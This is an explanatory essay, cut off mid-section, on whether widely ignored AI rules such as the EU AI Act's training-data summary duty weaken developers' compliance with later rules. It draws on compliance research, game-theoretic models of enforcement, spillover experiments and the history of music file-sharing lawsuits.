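# What widely ignored AI rules do to compliance among developers

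## What counts as a widely ignored rule

A widely ignored rule is one that is in force but that a large share of the people or firms it covers do not follow. The best-known example from technology is copyright law in the years of music file sharing. Such rules usually remain in force, and the authorities occasionally punish someone for breaking them. Laws on artificial intelligence have begun to produce similar cases.

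Suppose a law requires companies to publish a summary of the data they used to train an AI model. Most publish nothing, and no regulator reacts. A year later, the same legislature requires them to test their models for dangerous abilities. If they take the new rule less seriously than they would have if the regulator had enforced the old one, that is spillover, a change in how people treat one rule because of what happens with another. Researchers have tried to produce it in experiments. Among AI developers, it might show up in whether they think the rule-maker deserves obedience, how openly they deal with regulators, or how much safety work they do beyond what the law requires.

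### Four situations that look alike

A missing document can mean that a firm broke a clear rule, used a loophole, did not know the rule applied, or was subject to a rule that nobody checks. Recent AI regulation has examples of each.

The clear alleged breach is of the European Union's AI Act. Since August 2025 the Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products, to publish a summary of their training data. The think tank Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral 3 without any meaningful summary. Although this is an opinion piece by a campaigning organisation, the duty is about as clear as any in the Act.

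OpenAI later left a possible gap when it published a summary for its model GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, which searches for these summaries and grades them, explained in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) how this could be lawful. If Luna is the base model for Sol, OpenAI may not owe a second summary unless the two differ enough to count as separate models.

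Developers can ignore a rule because they don't know what it says. One publisher on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, declared its model outside the AI Act's general-purpose rules, saying that training had used less computation than the Act's threshold. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) points out that the Act's definition contains no such threshold. The number comes from a non-binding European Commission guideline.

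New York City barely checks compliance with its law on hiring software. State auditors called the enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

Only the clear breach involves defiance. A publisher that misreads a guideline has not learned that it can break the law and get away with it. A company that uses a gap may pay people to find gaps because it takes the law very seriously. Firms might also faithfully obey a rule that the regulator doesn't check. So if ignored rules do make developers take later rules less seriously, the effect should come mainly from breaches that developers recognise as breaches.

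Developers probably often break rules without knowing it. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) ran six invented AI systems through eight online questionnaire tools that small firms and lone developers use when they cannot afford a lawyer. Many of the 48 resulting reports did not establish whether the person answering counted as the system's maker or only its user, though their duties depend on this. A developer can therefore get a reassuring report and still be in breach.

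### Legitimacy and how to see it

Legitimacy is the belief that a rule-maker is entitled to be obeyed, apart from fear of punishment. Levi, Sachs and Tyler model it in two stages: value-based legitimacy, a felt obligation to obey, and behavioural legitimacy, the compliance that follows from it. A researcher could study the first stage among developers by asking engineers and executives why they follow a rule. The second is harder to measure because firms that comply out of fear file the same paperwork as firms that comply out of obligation. To distinguish them, a researcher has to observe firms when nobody can punish them.

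The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring them until 2 August 2026. In December 2025, Open Future complained that training-data summaries were missing. Five days after the Commission gained the power to fine, AIAL reported that many more providers had published theirs. The timing fits fear of fines better than a sense of duty, but the companies may also have needed a year to work out an unfamiliar form.

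Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, link the effectiveness of regulation both to people's consent to commands and to their active cooperation with the authorities. A developer would cooperate by reporting an incident before a journalist does, answering a request for information fully, or letting officials test a model before release. Withdrawing from a market is a more ambiguous sign. Tao and colleagues note that Meta declined to release an advanced model in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. That decision can be read as hostility to the rules or as a strict way of complying with them.

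A voluntary safety practice is testing, disclosure or restraint that a developer undertakes without a legal requirement. The most elaborate form is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does at each level of risk. The useful test is whether the developer still follows its framework when doing so delays a product. A smaller practice is describing a model's weaknesses in its model card, the page of documentation that goes with it. An earlier check of 100 model cards, cited by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, found that they usually included technical details but largely lacked safety information. Any count of voluntary practices can mislead, because when a law starts to require something that developers already did by choice, the count falls while conduct stays the same.

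Much of this work may rest on conditional cooperation, which means following a rule or standard as long as enough others do.

### Selective enforcement and compliance culture

Selective enforcement means punishing only a few violators of a rule that many break, either because the government chooses to or because it lacks staff. *Voting for Forbearance* (Holland, 2015), a study of Latin American cities, separates these two reasons. It defines forbearance as "intentional and revocable government leniency toward violations of the law", which requires a state that could enforce the law, chooses not to, and can reverse that choice. A state that lacks the inspectors to enforce the law is weak rather than forbearing.

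Holland warns that widespread noncompliance can threaten a state's legitimacy, but also gives evidence that leniency can win support. In a survey experiment in Bogotá, 60% of poor voters thought a candidate who promised not to enforce the law served their interests, compared with 25% for a candidate who planned to enforce it. Developers might likewise think better of a regulator that doesn't enforce a bad rule.

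American draft registration is an extreme case of selective enforcement. In 1980 a presidential proclamation ordered young men to register for possible military service. An estimated 674,000 did not, and the government had indicted 13 of them, about one in 52,000, by the time the dispute reached the appeals court. Finding the others would have been slow and costly, so officials pursued men who had written in to say they refused to register or whom other people had reported. One of the 13 argued that the government was punishing protest. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Wayte v. United States* (1985). It held that a defendant had to prove that the policy had both a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose, and that it was not enough that officials knew in advance that the policy would fall mainly on vocal objectors.

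The policy's incentives are more relevant to AI than its lawfulness. Enforcement that depends on self-reports punishes people who are candid, and a developer that sees this has a reason to disclose less the next time something goes wrong. The American government reduced this effect by sending warning letters and FBI agents, offering a grace period, and not prosecuting men who registered late. That comes close to a safe harbour, a promise not to punish conduct that meets stated conditions, such as prompt self-reporting.

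Compliance culture is the shared habits and expectations in a firm or profession about whether people follow rules. The phrase is popular with regulators and consultants but deserves some suspicion. Interligi built a framework for it in *Compliance culture* (2010), with legitimacy as one of three core dimensions, but Interligi's *An exploration of organisation culture of compliance* (2017) still described the concept as lacking both a theoretical foundation and empirical evidence that it influences outcomes. It is also easy to reason in circles by inferring a bad culture from violations and then using that culture to explain them.

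Better evidence would come from elsewhere in the firm, such as whether anyone can delay a launch over a legal problem. Another sign is symbolic compliance, in which developers publish statements that look like compliance without changing their conduct. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 1,394 model, dataset and application pages on Hugging Face that mention the AI Act, and 1,129 of them have a statement about compliance or responsibility, typically a sentence or a paragraph. The statements tend to assign responsibility, sometimes to whoever downloads the model, and include little on how anyone meets it. Some of those publishers may have done the compliance work but described it badly.

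### Who has to follow what

"Developer" covers very different groups. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. There are few of them, they employ lawyers, and they deal with the same regulators repeatedly. Publishers of open-weight models release trained parameters that anyone can download and run, and they range from large companies to students. Hugging Face held just over three million model repositories in September 2026. Application builders put a model, often somebody else's, into a product. Other firms only use AI tools, such as a shop that runs a customer-service chatbot. The AI Act calls such a firm a deployer and gives it different duties from the provider that made the system.

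One company can belong to several of these groups. OpenAI, for example, sells access to closed models and has also released the open-weight GPT-OSS. The Act requires only a copyright policy and a training-data summary from publishers of free open-source models that pose no "systemic risk", its term for the dangers of the most capable models. To qualify for this exemption, a publisher must allow unrestricted use and disclose information about the model. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that many publishers rely on the exemption without meeting its conditions.

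The rules differ as much as the developers do.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | What can follow a breach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Fines, lawsuits or prosecution | The EU AI Act |
| Export control | A government | Fines or prosecution | American limits on sending encryption software abroad |
| Licence | The owner of a model or program | A lawsuit by the owner | Limits on use attached to an open-weight model |
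| Technical instruction | The owner of a website or system | Often only a block on the offender | A robots.txt file, which lists pages that automated crawlers should leave alone |
| A company's own commitment | The developer itself | Bad press and lost trust, unless a law or contract makes it binding | A safety framework |

Spillover is probably strongest between rules with the same maker, since a programmer who ignores a licence may not have formed any view about parliament. But rules also depend on one another in ways unrelated to attitudes. Providers are supposed to name the crawlers they use to collect web pages on the EU's form for training-data summaries, but AIAL found that some companies, including Mistral, left this out. A website owner who does not know a crawler's name cannot address a robots.txt instruction to it, so the omission makes robots.txt less effective, whatever anyone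 at Mistral thinks of it.

### Why the share of violators is hard to measure

The share of violators is the number of covered firms that fail to do what a rule demands, divided by the number of firms it covers. In practice, outsiders know neither number. *Rule-State Inference (RSI)* (2026), a statistical method for monitoring compliance, assumes that nobody observes compliance directly. Monitors must infer it from noisy signals, which may be missing because a firm is in breach.

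The first problem in measuring how widely a rule is ignored is choosing the denominator. The 1,394 Hugging Face pages that mention the AI Act are 0.033% of more than 4.2 million, but the other 99.967% can't be counted as ignoring the law. Many of those pages describe something other than a general-purpose model, and a publisher can comply without naming the Act. AIAL's counts are far closer to a true rate because the lab looks for a specific document from specific models. On 7 August 2026 it had found 39 summaries and thought 20 were missing. By early December, AIAL's running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 found and 46 missing. If each summary stands for one model, the missing share rose from 34% to 37%. But one summary can cover a family of models, as some of Google's do, and the lab decides which models need one. AIAL also reports that the documents are very hard to find,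 so a few of the missing ones may exist.

Public records can't always show whether a rule is being ignored. New York employers decide for themselves whether the hiring law covers their software, so a missing notice doesn't show whether they broke the law. *Null Compliance* (2024) takes its title from this situation. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) examined 480 AI incidents and found that 77.1% showed no evidence of the monitoring after release that Article 72 of the AI Act describes. The study acknowledges that missing public documents can reflect either a real failure or a limit of reporting. In addition, Article 72 concerns high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed central requirements for those systems to 2027 and 2028. The 77.1% is therefore the share of incidents with no public record of monitoring, and it shouldn't be quoted as a rate of lawbreaking.

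Official enforcement figures do not reliably measure how often a rule is broken. In 2010, the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed attempts to measure counterfeiting and piracy. Among the 25 largest American ports, the top three seized over 100 times more counterfeits per dollar of relevant imports than the bottom five. The GAO attributed this to differences in the skill of port staff and in how much they cared. Seizures therefore show only the minimum amount of illegal trade, and they largely reflect the inspectors' skill and effort. Fines against AI companies will likewise depend on regulators' skill and effort, so they will show only the minimum number of violations.

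The people who pay for surveys often want a particular answer. The Business Software Alliance, an industry association, put the American piracy rate for business software at 20% in 2008 and the loss at $9 billion. Experts whom the GAO interviewed questioned how the association extended its results to countries it had not surveyed, and they doubted the assumption that every pirated copy replaced a sale. The second objection applies to the dollar figure but not to the 20%. The GAO also found that the FBI had no record of the source of its widely repeated estimate that counterfeiting causes $200 billion to $250 billion in yearly losses.

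Developers benefit from a low count of violators, while campaigners for transparency have a cause to advance. Six of the 12 compliance checkers that Tao and colleagues examined come from commercial providers. Several providers advertise paid services alongside the free tool, so they benefit when customers worry about compliance.

For spillover, the true share may matter less than what developers believe it to be. A company that cooperates only if others do will react to what it thinks its competitors are doing, and it has to guess that from the same poor evidence as everyone else.

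### From consumers to companies

Most of the evidence on ignored rules is about individuals who downloaded songs, used drugs or failed to register for the draft. AI safety rules mostly bind a small number of companies. The AI Act's additional duties for models with systemic risk apply to only a few of the most capable models.

One of 674,000 young men can go unnoticed, while a regulator can list the frontier developers on a single page and write to all of them in an afternoon. At a company, lawyers and executives also weigh the decision to break a rule against a possible fine, so findings about individual guilt or embarrassment may not apply there. But a handful of competitors watch one another closely. If ten firms are subject to a rule and three stop following it, the other seven will probably know within weeks, and compliance could break down faster than it would in a large population.

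The older evidence applies better to the open-weight publishers and application builders on Hugging Face, who are numerous, hard to trace and often work alone. For frontier developers, the closest historical match is the American export controls on encryption, which bound software companies as well as hobbyists.

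## Whether breaking one rule weakens others

People have long feared that one widely broken law weakens others. Near the end of alcohol prohibition in the United States, prominent leaders worried that open defiance of the ban had weakened respect for unrelated laws. In 1975 the legal scholar Lawrence Friedman asked how much respect such laws erode, and where, but found little evidence to answer the question. Nadler, in *Flouting the Law* (2005), reported that an exhaustive search had found no test of the idea, although judges and professors had repeated it for decades. Nadler then ran three experiments, and other researchers have added more.

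What these experiments mean for AI developers depends on how breaking one rule would weaken others. There are at least four possible mechanisms, and they lead to different predictions about which rules would be affected.

### Four mechanisms

One way that breaking one rule could weaken others is through lost legitimacy. Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) found, in Nadler's summary, that people were more likely to obey everyday laws, such as those on littering, noise and parking, if they thought the particular act was wrong, and also if they felt a general duty to obey even laws they disagreed with. Tyler's later work links trust in police and judges to whether they use fair procedures. On this account, selective enforcement should do more harm than no enforcement. If a regulator fines one company out of forty for a missing document and never explains the choice, the other companies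 have a reason to doubt that regulator on every subject. If it fines nobody, they may think it weak, but they have learned little about whether it is fair.

The argument about lost moral credibility is narrower and concerns the content of the law. Paul Robinson and John Darley argued in *The Utility of Desert* (1997) that most people obey the law more because they want to do right or fear the disapproval of people around them than because they fear punishment. As Nadler explains their argument, criminal law can strengthen both motives as long as it roughly matches the community's judgements. This matters most when the harm behind a prohibition isn't obvious, because people then rely on the law to know that the act is harmful. If the law punishes conduct that nearly everyone considers blameless, people stop using it as a guide.

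The reasons for many AI safety rules aren't obvious. An engineer can't tell from a working product why its maker should have tested whether it helps people build chemical weapons. But a developer can stop believing a rule is useful without doubting anyone's right to make rules. For example, they can think without contradiction that the EU's training-data form is pointless and that the European Parliament is entitled to require it.

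Conditional cooperators, who comply as long as others do, can stop complying without changing their opinion of the law. *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan, 2005) cites a rule of thumb from Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War. Bowles reckoned that 20% of people would comply with any regulation, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would go along as long as the authorities caught and punished the 5%. Those percentages are an administrator's impression, but the idea behind them is plausible: people who would willingly follow a rule don't want to be the only ones following it. This explains why compliance with one rule collapses. For the damage to spread to other rules, a firm must also take its competitors' conduct on one rule as a sign of what they will do on the next.

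The remaining mechanism is reluctance to report others. Regulators can't watch everyone, so they depend on people reporting what they notice. Anyone breaking a rule has a good reason to avoid investigators, even those looking into something else.

### Why violators don't report each other

Acemoglu and Jackson built a mathematical model in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (2014; journal version 2017) of whether breaking one rule weakens others. Their opening example is duelling, which Louis XIII banned in France in 1626. He and Louis XIV even executed officers who took part. But the authorities rarely saw a duel, participants and bystanders belonged to a class that approved of the custom, and duelling went on for centuries.

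In the model, each person chooses how far to go in some harmful behaviour, such as evading tax or cutting corners on a product, on a scale from 0 to 1. People differ in how far they would like to go. Each then meets a random partner. People lose something when they depart from their own preference, when they behave differently from their partner, and when everyone else's behaviour harms them. Behaving differently from a partner can hurt a business because two firms that trade with each other will find it hard to hide a sale from the tax office if only one of them leaves it off the books.

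The law sets a cap on the behaviour. The state detects only some violations itself. When it misses one, the violator's partner can report it, and the authorities then force the violator down to the cap and impose a fine. A law-abiding partner always reports, because this brings the violator's conduct closer to the partner's own and reduces the general harm. A partner who is also over the cap keeps quiet, since an investigation would expose both of them. According to a summary on VoxEU, a site where economists explain their research, two violators also gain nothing by reporting because their behaviour already suits each other.

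The chance of punishment therefore depends on how many people obey. Let *e* be the chance that the state detects a violation unaided and *s* the share of people who obey. The authorities catch a violator with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*s*. For example, if *e* is 5% and 90% of people obey, a violator faces a risk of about 90% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9). If only 30% obey, the risk falls to about 34%, even though the police are just as active. A lower risk tempts more people to break the law, which lowers the risk further.

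If the fine is high enough, everybody obeys. Below that level, the same law and fine can lead to full obedience or widespread violation, depending on what people expect of one another. When the fine rises moderately, fewer people break the law, but those who still do go further, because they now expect the other violators they meet to be more extreme.

In Acemoglu and Jackson's model of changes in the law, people fix their behaviour when they are young, then deal with one partner from the generation before them and one from the generation after. Suppose the government suddenly imposes a cap far below what people usually do. The older generation is allowed to carry on, since its conduct was lawful when it began, and it is free to report the young. But it doesn't want to, because a young partner forced down to the cap would be badly mismatched with an older one. The young foresee this, so in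 the first period they all ignore the cap. Later, those with the mildest preferences start to obey and to report others, but by then there are too many violators, and society settles at the lowest level of compliance possible under the law.

If the government lowers the cap in small steps, each new cap is close to what the previous generation already does. The young can easily obey it, which keeps their conduct close to that of their older partners and avoids the risk of a fine. Their conduct becomes the norm, and the next step starts from there. The government ends up with the same strict law, and everybody obeys it.

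Acemoglu and Jackson prove this contrast only for a special case where the state rarely detects violations itself, people care far more about matching their partners than about their own preferences, and people look only at the previous generation. They say the general insight holds more widely.

In this model, delaying punishment doesn't make a law gradual. The EU allowed a year without fines for missing training-data summaries, but the requirement was still as far from what developers were used to as on the first day.

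The model comes closest to spillover when Acemoglu and Jackson add a second law. A person who breaks either law can't report violations of either, because investigators would also uncover that person's own violations. A firm that reports a partner's pollution, for instance, risks an investigation of its own tax records. If the second law is very strict, many people break it and stop reporting violations of the first, so those violations rise too. Acemoglu and Jackson suggest that this may happen in American inner cities, where laws against small-scale drug crime could make laws against theft or gangs ineffective. They would loosen the strict law rather than enforce it harder.

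A second law can also increase obedience to the first if the two are about equally strict, because people who obey both can still report a partner. So the model gives reason to worry about adding a rule that most people will break, but not about adding rules in general.

How much of this applies to AI depends on who knows about violations. Acemoglu and Jackson point out that competitors make poor informers because they rarely have hard evidence, whereas business partners have seen the work. A frontier developer's partners include cloud companies, outside evaluators and firms that build on its models. A firm that has skipped its own duties under the AI Act might well hesitate to report its supplier to the European Commission. But employees also report wrongdoing, and most of them have no violation of their own to hide. The mechanism should also be weaker where law-abiding firms do business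 with violators than among smugglers, who mostly deal with each other.

Acemoglu and Jackson illustrate the theory but do not test it. For example, they cite an estimate that people in Greece evaded 30% of taxes in 2011, compared with 7% in the United Kingdom. Reluctance to report evaders may explain part of that difference, but so may many other factors.

### A small model of conditional cooperation

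Compliance can also unravel without any reporting. The numbers in the following illustration are invented, and it includes only fines and conditional cooperation.

A large group of firms faces a rule, and their costs of complying are spread evenly from €0 to €100,000. A firm complies if its cost is below the sum of the expected fine for not complying (the size of the fine times the chance of getting it) and €60,000 times the share of firms that comply. This second amount stands for whatever makes a rule easier to follow when others follow it too, such as knowing that competitors aren't saving money by cheating.

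Call the expected fine *F* and the share of complying firms *s*. Because costs are evenly spread, the share of firms with a cost below any given amount is that amount divided by 100. Compliance therefore settles where

*s* = (*F* + 60*s*) / 100, which simplifies to *s* = *F* / 40.

An expected fine of 20 gives 50% compliance. An expected fine of 10 gives 25%.

Cutting the fine by 10 thus lowers compliance by 25 percentage points. The lower fine directly causes 10% of firms to stop complying. This reduces the benefit of complying alongside others by 6 (60 × 0.10), so another 6% of firms stop. That causes another 3.6% to stop, and so on, and the series 10 + 6 + 3.6 + … adds up to 25. The same arithmetic applies when the regulator raises the fine, so an expected fine of 30 would give 75% compliance.

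Suppose the expected fine stays at 20, but enforcement starts to look arbitrary because firms see the regulator punish one violator and ignore a worse one. They can no longer assume that cheating competitors will be punished, and they care less about being in line with the others. If the 60 drops to 30 as a result, compliance settles at 20/70, or about 29%, although the rule, the fine and the chance of being fined are unchanged. To get back to 50% by fines alone, the regulator would have to raise the expected fine from 20 to 35.

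If the arbitrary enforcement concerned some other rule, this fall from 50% to 29% would be spillover. The model can't show whether spillover happens, or whether the 60 drops to 30 or to 58, because that depends on how people behave.

### Intentions, pens and dice

Nadler's first experiment measured intentions. Ninety-eight students read six newspaper stories, three of them about laws on government seizure of property, income tax, and letting landlords search apartments without a warrant. One group read versions that stressed the benefits of these laws, and the other read versions that made them look unjust. Then, in what seemed to be a separate study, a different experimenter asked the students how likely they were, from 0% to 100%, to commit eight common offences.

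Students who had read about unjust laws said they were more willing to break the law than those who had read about just laws. The overall difference was 0.41 standard deviations, a small to medium effect by the usual convention. It was clearest for illegally copying software, weaker for parking illegally, eating a grocery item without paying and taking office supplies, and almost absent for tax. Nadler had no group that read nothing about laws, so the stories about just laws may have made students more law-abiding, rather than the stories about unjust laws making them less so.

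The two other experiments come closer to measuring conduct, though still in an invented setting. Participants acted as jurors in the trial of a homeless man who had stolen a shopping cart and faced life in prison under a three-strikes rule if convicted. The evidence was plain and the judge told them to apply the law, so voting not guilty meant refusing to follow it. Before the trial, participants had learned about a man who walked away while his friend murdered a child. Some read that the man went to prison for a year, and others that he went unpunished.

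Among 228 students, 43% of those who read that the man went unpunished voted not guilty, against 41% of those who read that he went to prison. Nadler then repeated the experiment online with 149 adults and found a large gap, 39% against 16%. However, neither figure differed reliably from the 24% in a third group that had not read about the murder. It is also doubtful that jurors who spare a man a life sentence have much in common with a company that saves money by skipping a test. Nadler acknowledges that the jurors apparently wanted to do justice and had nothing to gain.

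In *Moral spillovers*, Mullen and Nadler (2008) studied what people did when they thought nobody could tell. Students read about a doctor tried for an unlawful abortion, who was acquitted in some versions and convicted in others. Afterwards they were supposed to return a borrowed pen, which the researchers had marked with invisible ink. Among students with strong pro-choice views, none kept the pen after reading of an acquittal, but 25% did after reading of a conviction. Among the other students, 15% kept it after an acquittal and 4% after a conviction. Only 40 of the 115 students in the analysis read about a conviction, so the result depends on a few pens.

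The researchers also varied whether the trial was fair, but this made no significant difference to pen-taking. The result fits poorly with the legitimacy mechanism, since Tyler's work suggests that fair procedures should protect obedience. Mullen and Nadler's explanation is that procedure matters less when people are already certain which outcome is right. People aren't that certain about many questions involving AI rules, so fair procedure may matter more there.

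In a second study, Mullen and Nadler asked 106 adults to write about someone else's immoral act, about a time they were angry, or about an ordinary Tuesday. Participants then tossed a coin in private and reported the result, knowing that tails would let them earn up to two dollars. In the first group, 76% reported tails, compared with 63% of the angry group and 60.5% of the Tuesday group. Only the 76% differed reliably from the 50% expected from honest reporting. Mullen and Nadler conclude that people who recalled an immoral act cheated more than the others did, but they didn't compare the groups with one another, as that conclusion requires.

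*Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers* (Goerg, Himmler and König, 2024) reports the most informative experiments, because they measured conduct and varied how similar the rule participants saw kept or broken was to the one they then faced. In a Berlin laboratory, 278 people first saw an earlier participant's report of a die roll, which was honest for some and false for others. The rule was to report the number truthfully, but higher numbers paid more. Each person then did a task of their own, in which breaking the rule also earned more money.

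In the same die-report task, 64% of people who had seen an honest report lied, compared with 84% of those who had seen a lie. In a task that required people to say truthfully which side of a screen had more dots, the rate of violations rose from 52% to 72%, nearly the same increase. In a task that required them to wait at a virtual red light, it rose only from 55% to 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. A separate panel had rated the dots rule as more similar to the die rule than the red-light rule was. The tasks involved no punishment and no law or regulator that could lose legitimacy. Goerg and colleagues think conditional compliance is a major cause of the spread, though perhaps not the only one.

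In a follow-up with 162 people, some participants got the chance to lie about the die themselves before they came to the red lights. In this group, those who had seen a lie crossed 79% of red lights, against 61% for those who had seen an honest report. Other participants could only confirm the correct number on the die, and they crossed 71% of red lights whether they had seen a lie or an honest report. Apparently, seeing a violation makes people more likely to break unrelated rules only if they also join in. The comparison is noisy, though. Among people who had seen an honest report, the share of red lights crossed ranged from 55% to 71% across the three versions of the experiment, a difference almost as large as the 18-point effect.

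Goerg and colleagues also hired 99 people for what looked like an ordinary library job, typing details of books into a database. For the first 25 minutes, some of the workers instead collected information from texts about celebrities who had evaded tax or been accused of it. Each desk had 20 pens that weren't needed for the work. In the two groups that read about tax evasion, 32% and 25% of workers stole at least one pen, compared with 4% and 0% in the two comparison groups. Each group had about 25 people, so this was 14 workers compared with one. The workers who read about tax evasion still entered just as many books. Another panel had rated the rule against evading tax as closer to the rule against stealing at work than to the duty to work hard.

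Together, the experiments that measured conduct support spillover, but within limits. News of tax evasion led to theft but not to laziness. The effects appeared within minutes or hours, and nobody knows how long they last, as Nadler says of the earlier experiments.

Drivers often exceed the speed limit. In Nadler's first experiment, students in both groups said they were very likely to speed, and the stories about unjust laws made no reliable difference to their answers. Yet most people who speed don't shoplift, which also suggests that contempt for one law doesn't easily spread to others.

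In surveys that Nadler cites, people who feel strongly that an act is wrong are the least likely to report having done it. That may explain why people who speed don't generally steal, since their objection to theft never depended on respect for traffic law. Breaking one rule should therefore do most to weaken the rules that people follow mainly because they are rules. For AI developers, those are probably requirements for documentation, notices and registration, more than a requirement to test whether a model can help make biological weapons, which many engineers would think worth doing anyway. Similarity between rules also matters, so developers who neglect training-data summaries might well neglect incident reports, since both are disclosures to a regulator.

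Ignorance of the law also limits the damage. In research that Nadler describes, residents of four American states had nearly identical beliefs about what the criminal law required, although the law differed between the states. They mostly assumed that it matched their own moral views. People who don't know what a law requires can't resent it. Many small publishers of AI models may not know what the rules require, but frontier developers, which have legal staff, do.

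### When another firm gets the fine

None of these experiments involved a company deciding whether to obey a regulator. Thornton and colleagues studied such decisions, though they relied on what firms told them. They chose eight cases from 2000 in which the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had announced severe penalties for pollution. They then spoke by phone with the person responsible for environmental compliance at each of 233 facilities in the same industries and states.

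Only 42% of respondents recognised the case from their own industry when the interviewer described it. But 89% could recall a fine against some company, and 63% said that news of a penalty elsewhere had at some point led them to act. Most often they had reviewed their existing programmes, which 57% reported, while 32% reported installing new equipment.

The survey fits poorly with the standard theory of deterrence, in which a fine against one firm makes other firms comply by raising their estimate of their own risk. Facilities that rated the risk of detection and a fine as high were no more likely to have acted than the rest. Most respondents who guessed the size of the fine in their industry's case put it about ten times too low. But for each case that a respondent could describe, up to two, the odds that the facility had acted were about 2.7 times higher.

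Thornton and colleagues think that most of these firms already meant to comply, and that news of a penalty reminded them to check whether they did. They think the news also reassured firms that spending money on compliance wasn't foolish, since competitors who cheated were being punished. The evidence for reassurance is indirect. Respondents often spoke disapprovingly of the punished firms ("Bottom line was they didn't care"), and 85% thought the penalty in their industry's case was reasonable, while most of the others thought it too lenient. But the researchers didn't ask managers whether they would have spent less on compliance if the violators had gone unpunished.

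If reassurance works this way, then failing to enforce a rule weakens compliance most among the firms that obeyed it. A company that hired people to write its training-data summary, and then sees rivals go unpunished for publishing none, has a reason to spend less on the next requirement. A single fine may not repair this. Bowles's 75% go along when the authorities punish the 5% who cheat, and punishing 5% is feasible. When over a third of the expected documents seem to be missing, as in AIAL's count of training-data summaries, a fine against one company mostly draws attention to the others that got away. *Motivating Management* (Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan, 2004), an interview study of chemical and electroplating firms, found that the overall effect of sustained inspection and enforcement mattered far more to managers than individual cases did.

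Environmental law also shows that a system of rules can survive many violations. Thornton and colleagues cite a 2003 EPA survey in which about a quarter of the 6,600 facilities with the largest discharges had been in "significant noncompliance". They also cite a survey of environmental lawyers, who blamed violations on the number and complexity of the rules far more than on the cost of following them. Many of these violations were therefore probably not defiance.

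American governments had been seriously enforcing environmental law for more than 25 years when Thornton and colleagues phoned managers for their study. Many managers assumed that rules came with inspections and penalties, even if they had not heard of a recent case. Thornton and colleagues warn that their findings reveal little about the early years of a regulatory programme, when each penalty may matter much more. The European Commission has only recently gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose AI models, so those providers have no such history of enforcement.

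## Music file sharing and the lawsuits against users

American record companies also had little history of enforcing copyright against individuals when they began suing music listeners in 2003. Copyright law forbade people to copy and distribute recordings without permission, but copyright owners had pursued commercial pirates and left the public alone. In *When Code Isn't Law*, Tim Wu (2003) found almost no cases before 1990 of anyone enforcing copyright against individuals for copying at home.

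Napster ended that restraint. A college student wrote the program, which appeared in 1999 and let people copy songs from one another's computers over a peer-to-peer network. The record industry sued Napster that December and eventually shut it down, but by then its users had other programs. In early 2004 the Pew Internet and American Life Project, a survey group, conservatively estimated that more than 20 million Americans used peer-to-peer software, about one in six of those with internet access.

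### Choosing whom to sue

The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade group, announced the first 261 lawsuits against individuals on 8 September 2003. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposed the lawsuits, published a history of them, *RIAA v. The People*, in 2008. The RIAA had sued 16,087 people by the end of 2005 and stopped publishing monthly counts soon afterwards. EFF's figure of at least 30,000 people by 2008 is based partly on news reports and includes people whom the companies only threatened to sue.

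If 20 million people were sharing files at any one time, about one in 670 faced a legal threat over five years. The true rate was lower, because people started and stopped during that period, so more than 20 million shared files at some point. The risk was still far higher than the risk of indictment in the draft-registration case, but a file sharer could reasonably expect never to hear from a lawyer.

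The companies saw only part of what people did, so they couldn't just pick the worst offenders. Their investigators ran ordinary file-sharing software, searched for recordings the companies owned, and noted the internet addresses of the computers offering them. To get a customer's name, they had to go to the internet provider. At first the RIAA relied on a 1998 law that seemed to let copyright owners demand names without filing a lawsuit. An appeals court rejected that reading in December 2003, after the RIAA had issued more than 3,000 demands. From January 2004 the companies sued unnamed "John Does" and asked judges to order the providers to identify them.

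This method caught people who let others copy from their folders but missed those who only downloaded, so people could avoid a lawsuit by no longer sharing and still download music. The draft prosecutions had a similar bias against people who acted openly.

The lawsuits also targeted some people by mistake. The RIAA accused a Massachusetts grandmother of downloading rap with Kazaa, a program that ran only on Windows, though she owned a Macintosh. It withdrew the case, and a spokesperson said, "When you go fishing with a driftnet, sometimes you catch a dolphin." Most people settled, usually for a few thousand dollars, because a defence would have cost more. Depoorter and Van Hiel describe the result in *Copyright Alert Enforcement* (2015) as a "litigation lottery", in which the press portrayed defendants as unlucky scapegoats for a whole generation.

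An enforcer who can reach only a few violators has a strong reason to make an example of each one, with penalties that look absurd beside what the person did. If a file sharer had a one-in-670 chance of paying a $3,000 settlement, the expected cost was about $4.50 for five years of free music. To raise that to $100 at the same odds, the companies would have needed settlements of $67,000.

The RIAA also tried an amnesty, called Clean Slate. It agreed not to sue file sharers who identified themselves, deleted their music and signed a promise to stop. But the RIAA owned no copyrights, so it couldn't stop record labels or songwriters from suing. It also reserved the right to hand over the names if another copyright owner obtained a subpoena, and it excluded anyone already under investigation, though applicants had no way of knowing whether they were. Only 1,108 people signed before the RIAA dropped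 the programme in April 2004.

### What the juries awarded

American copyright law lets a court award statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. The record companies needed this because nobody could tell how often strangers had copied a song from a user's folder, or how many of them would otherwise have bought it. The RIAA's letters routinely warned that damages could reach $150,000.

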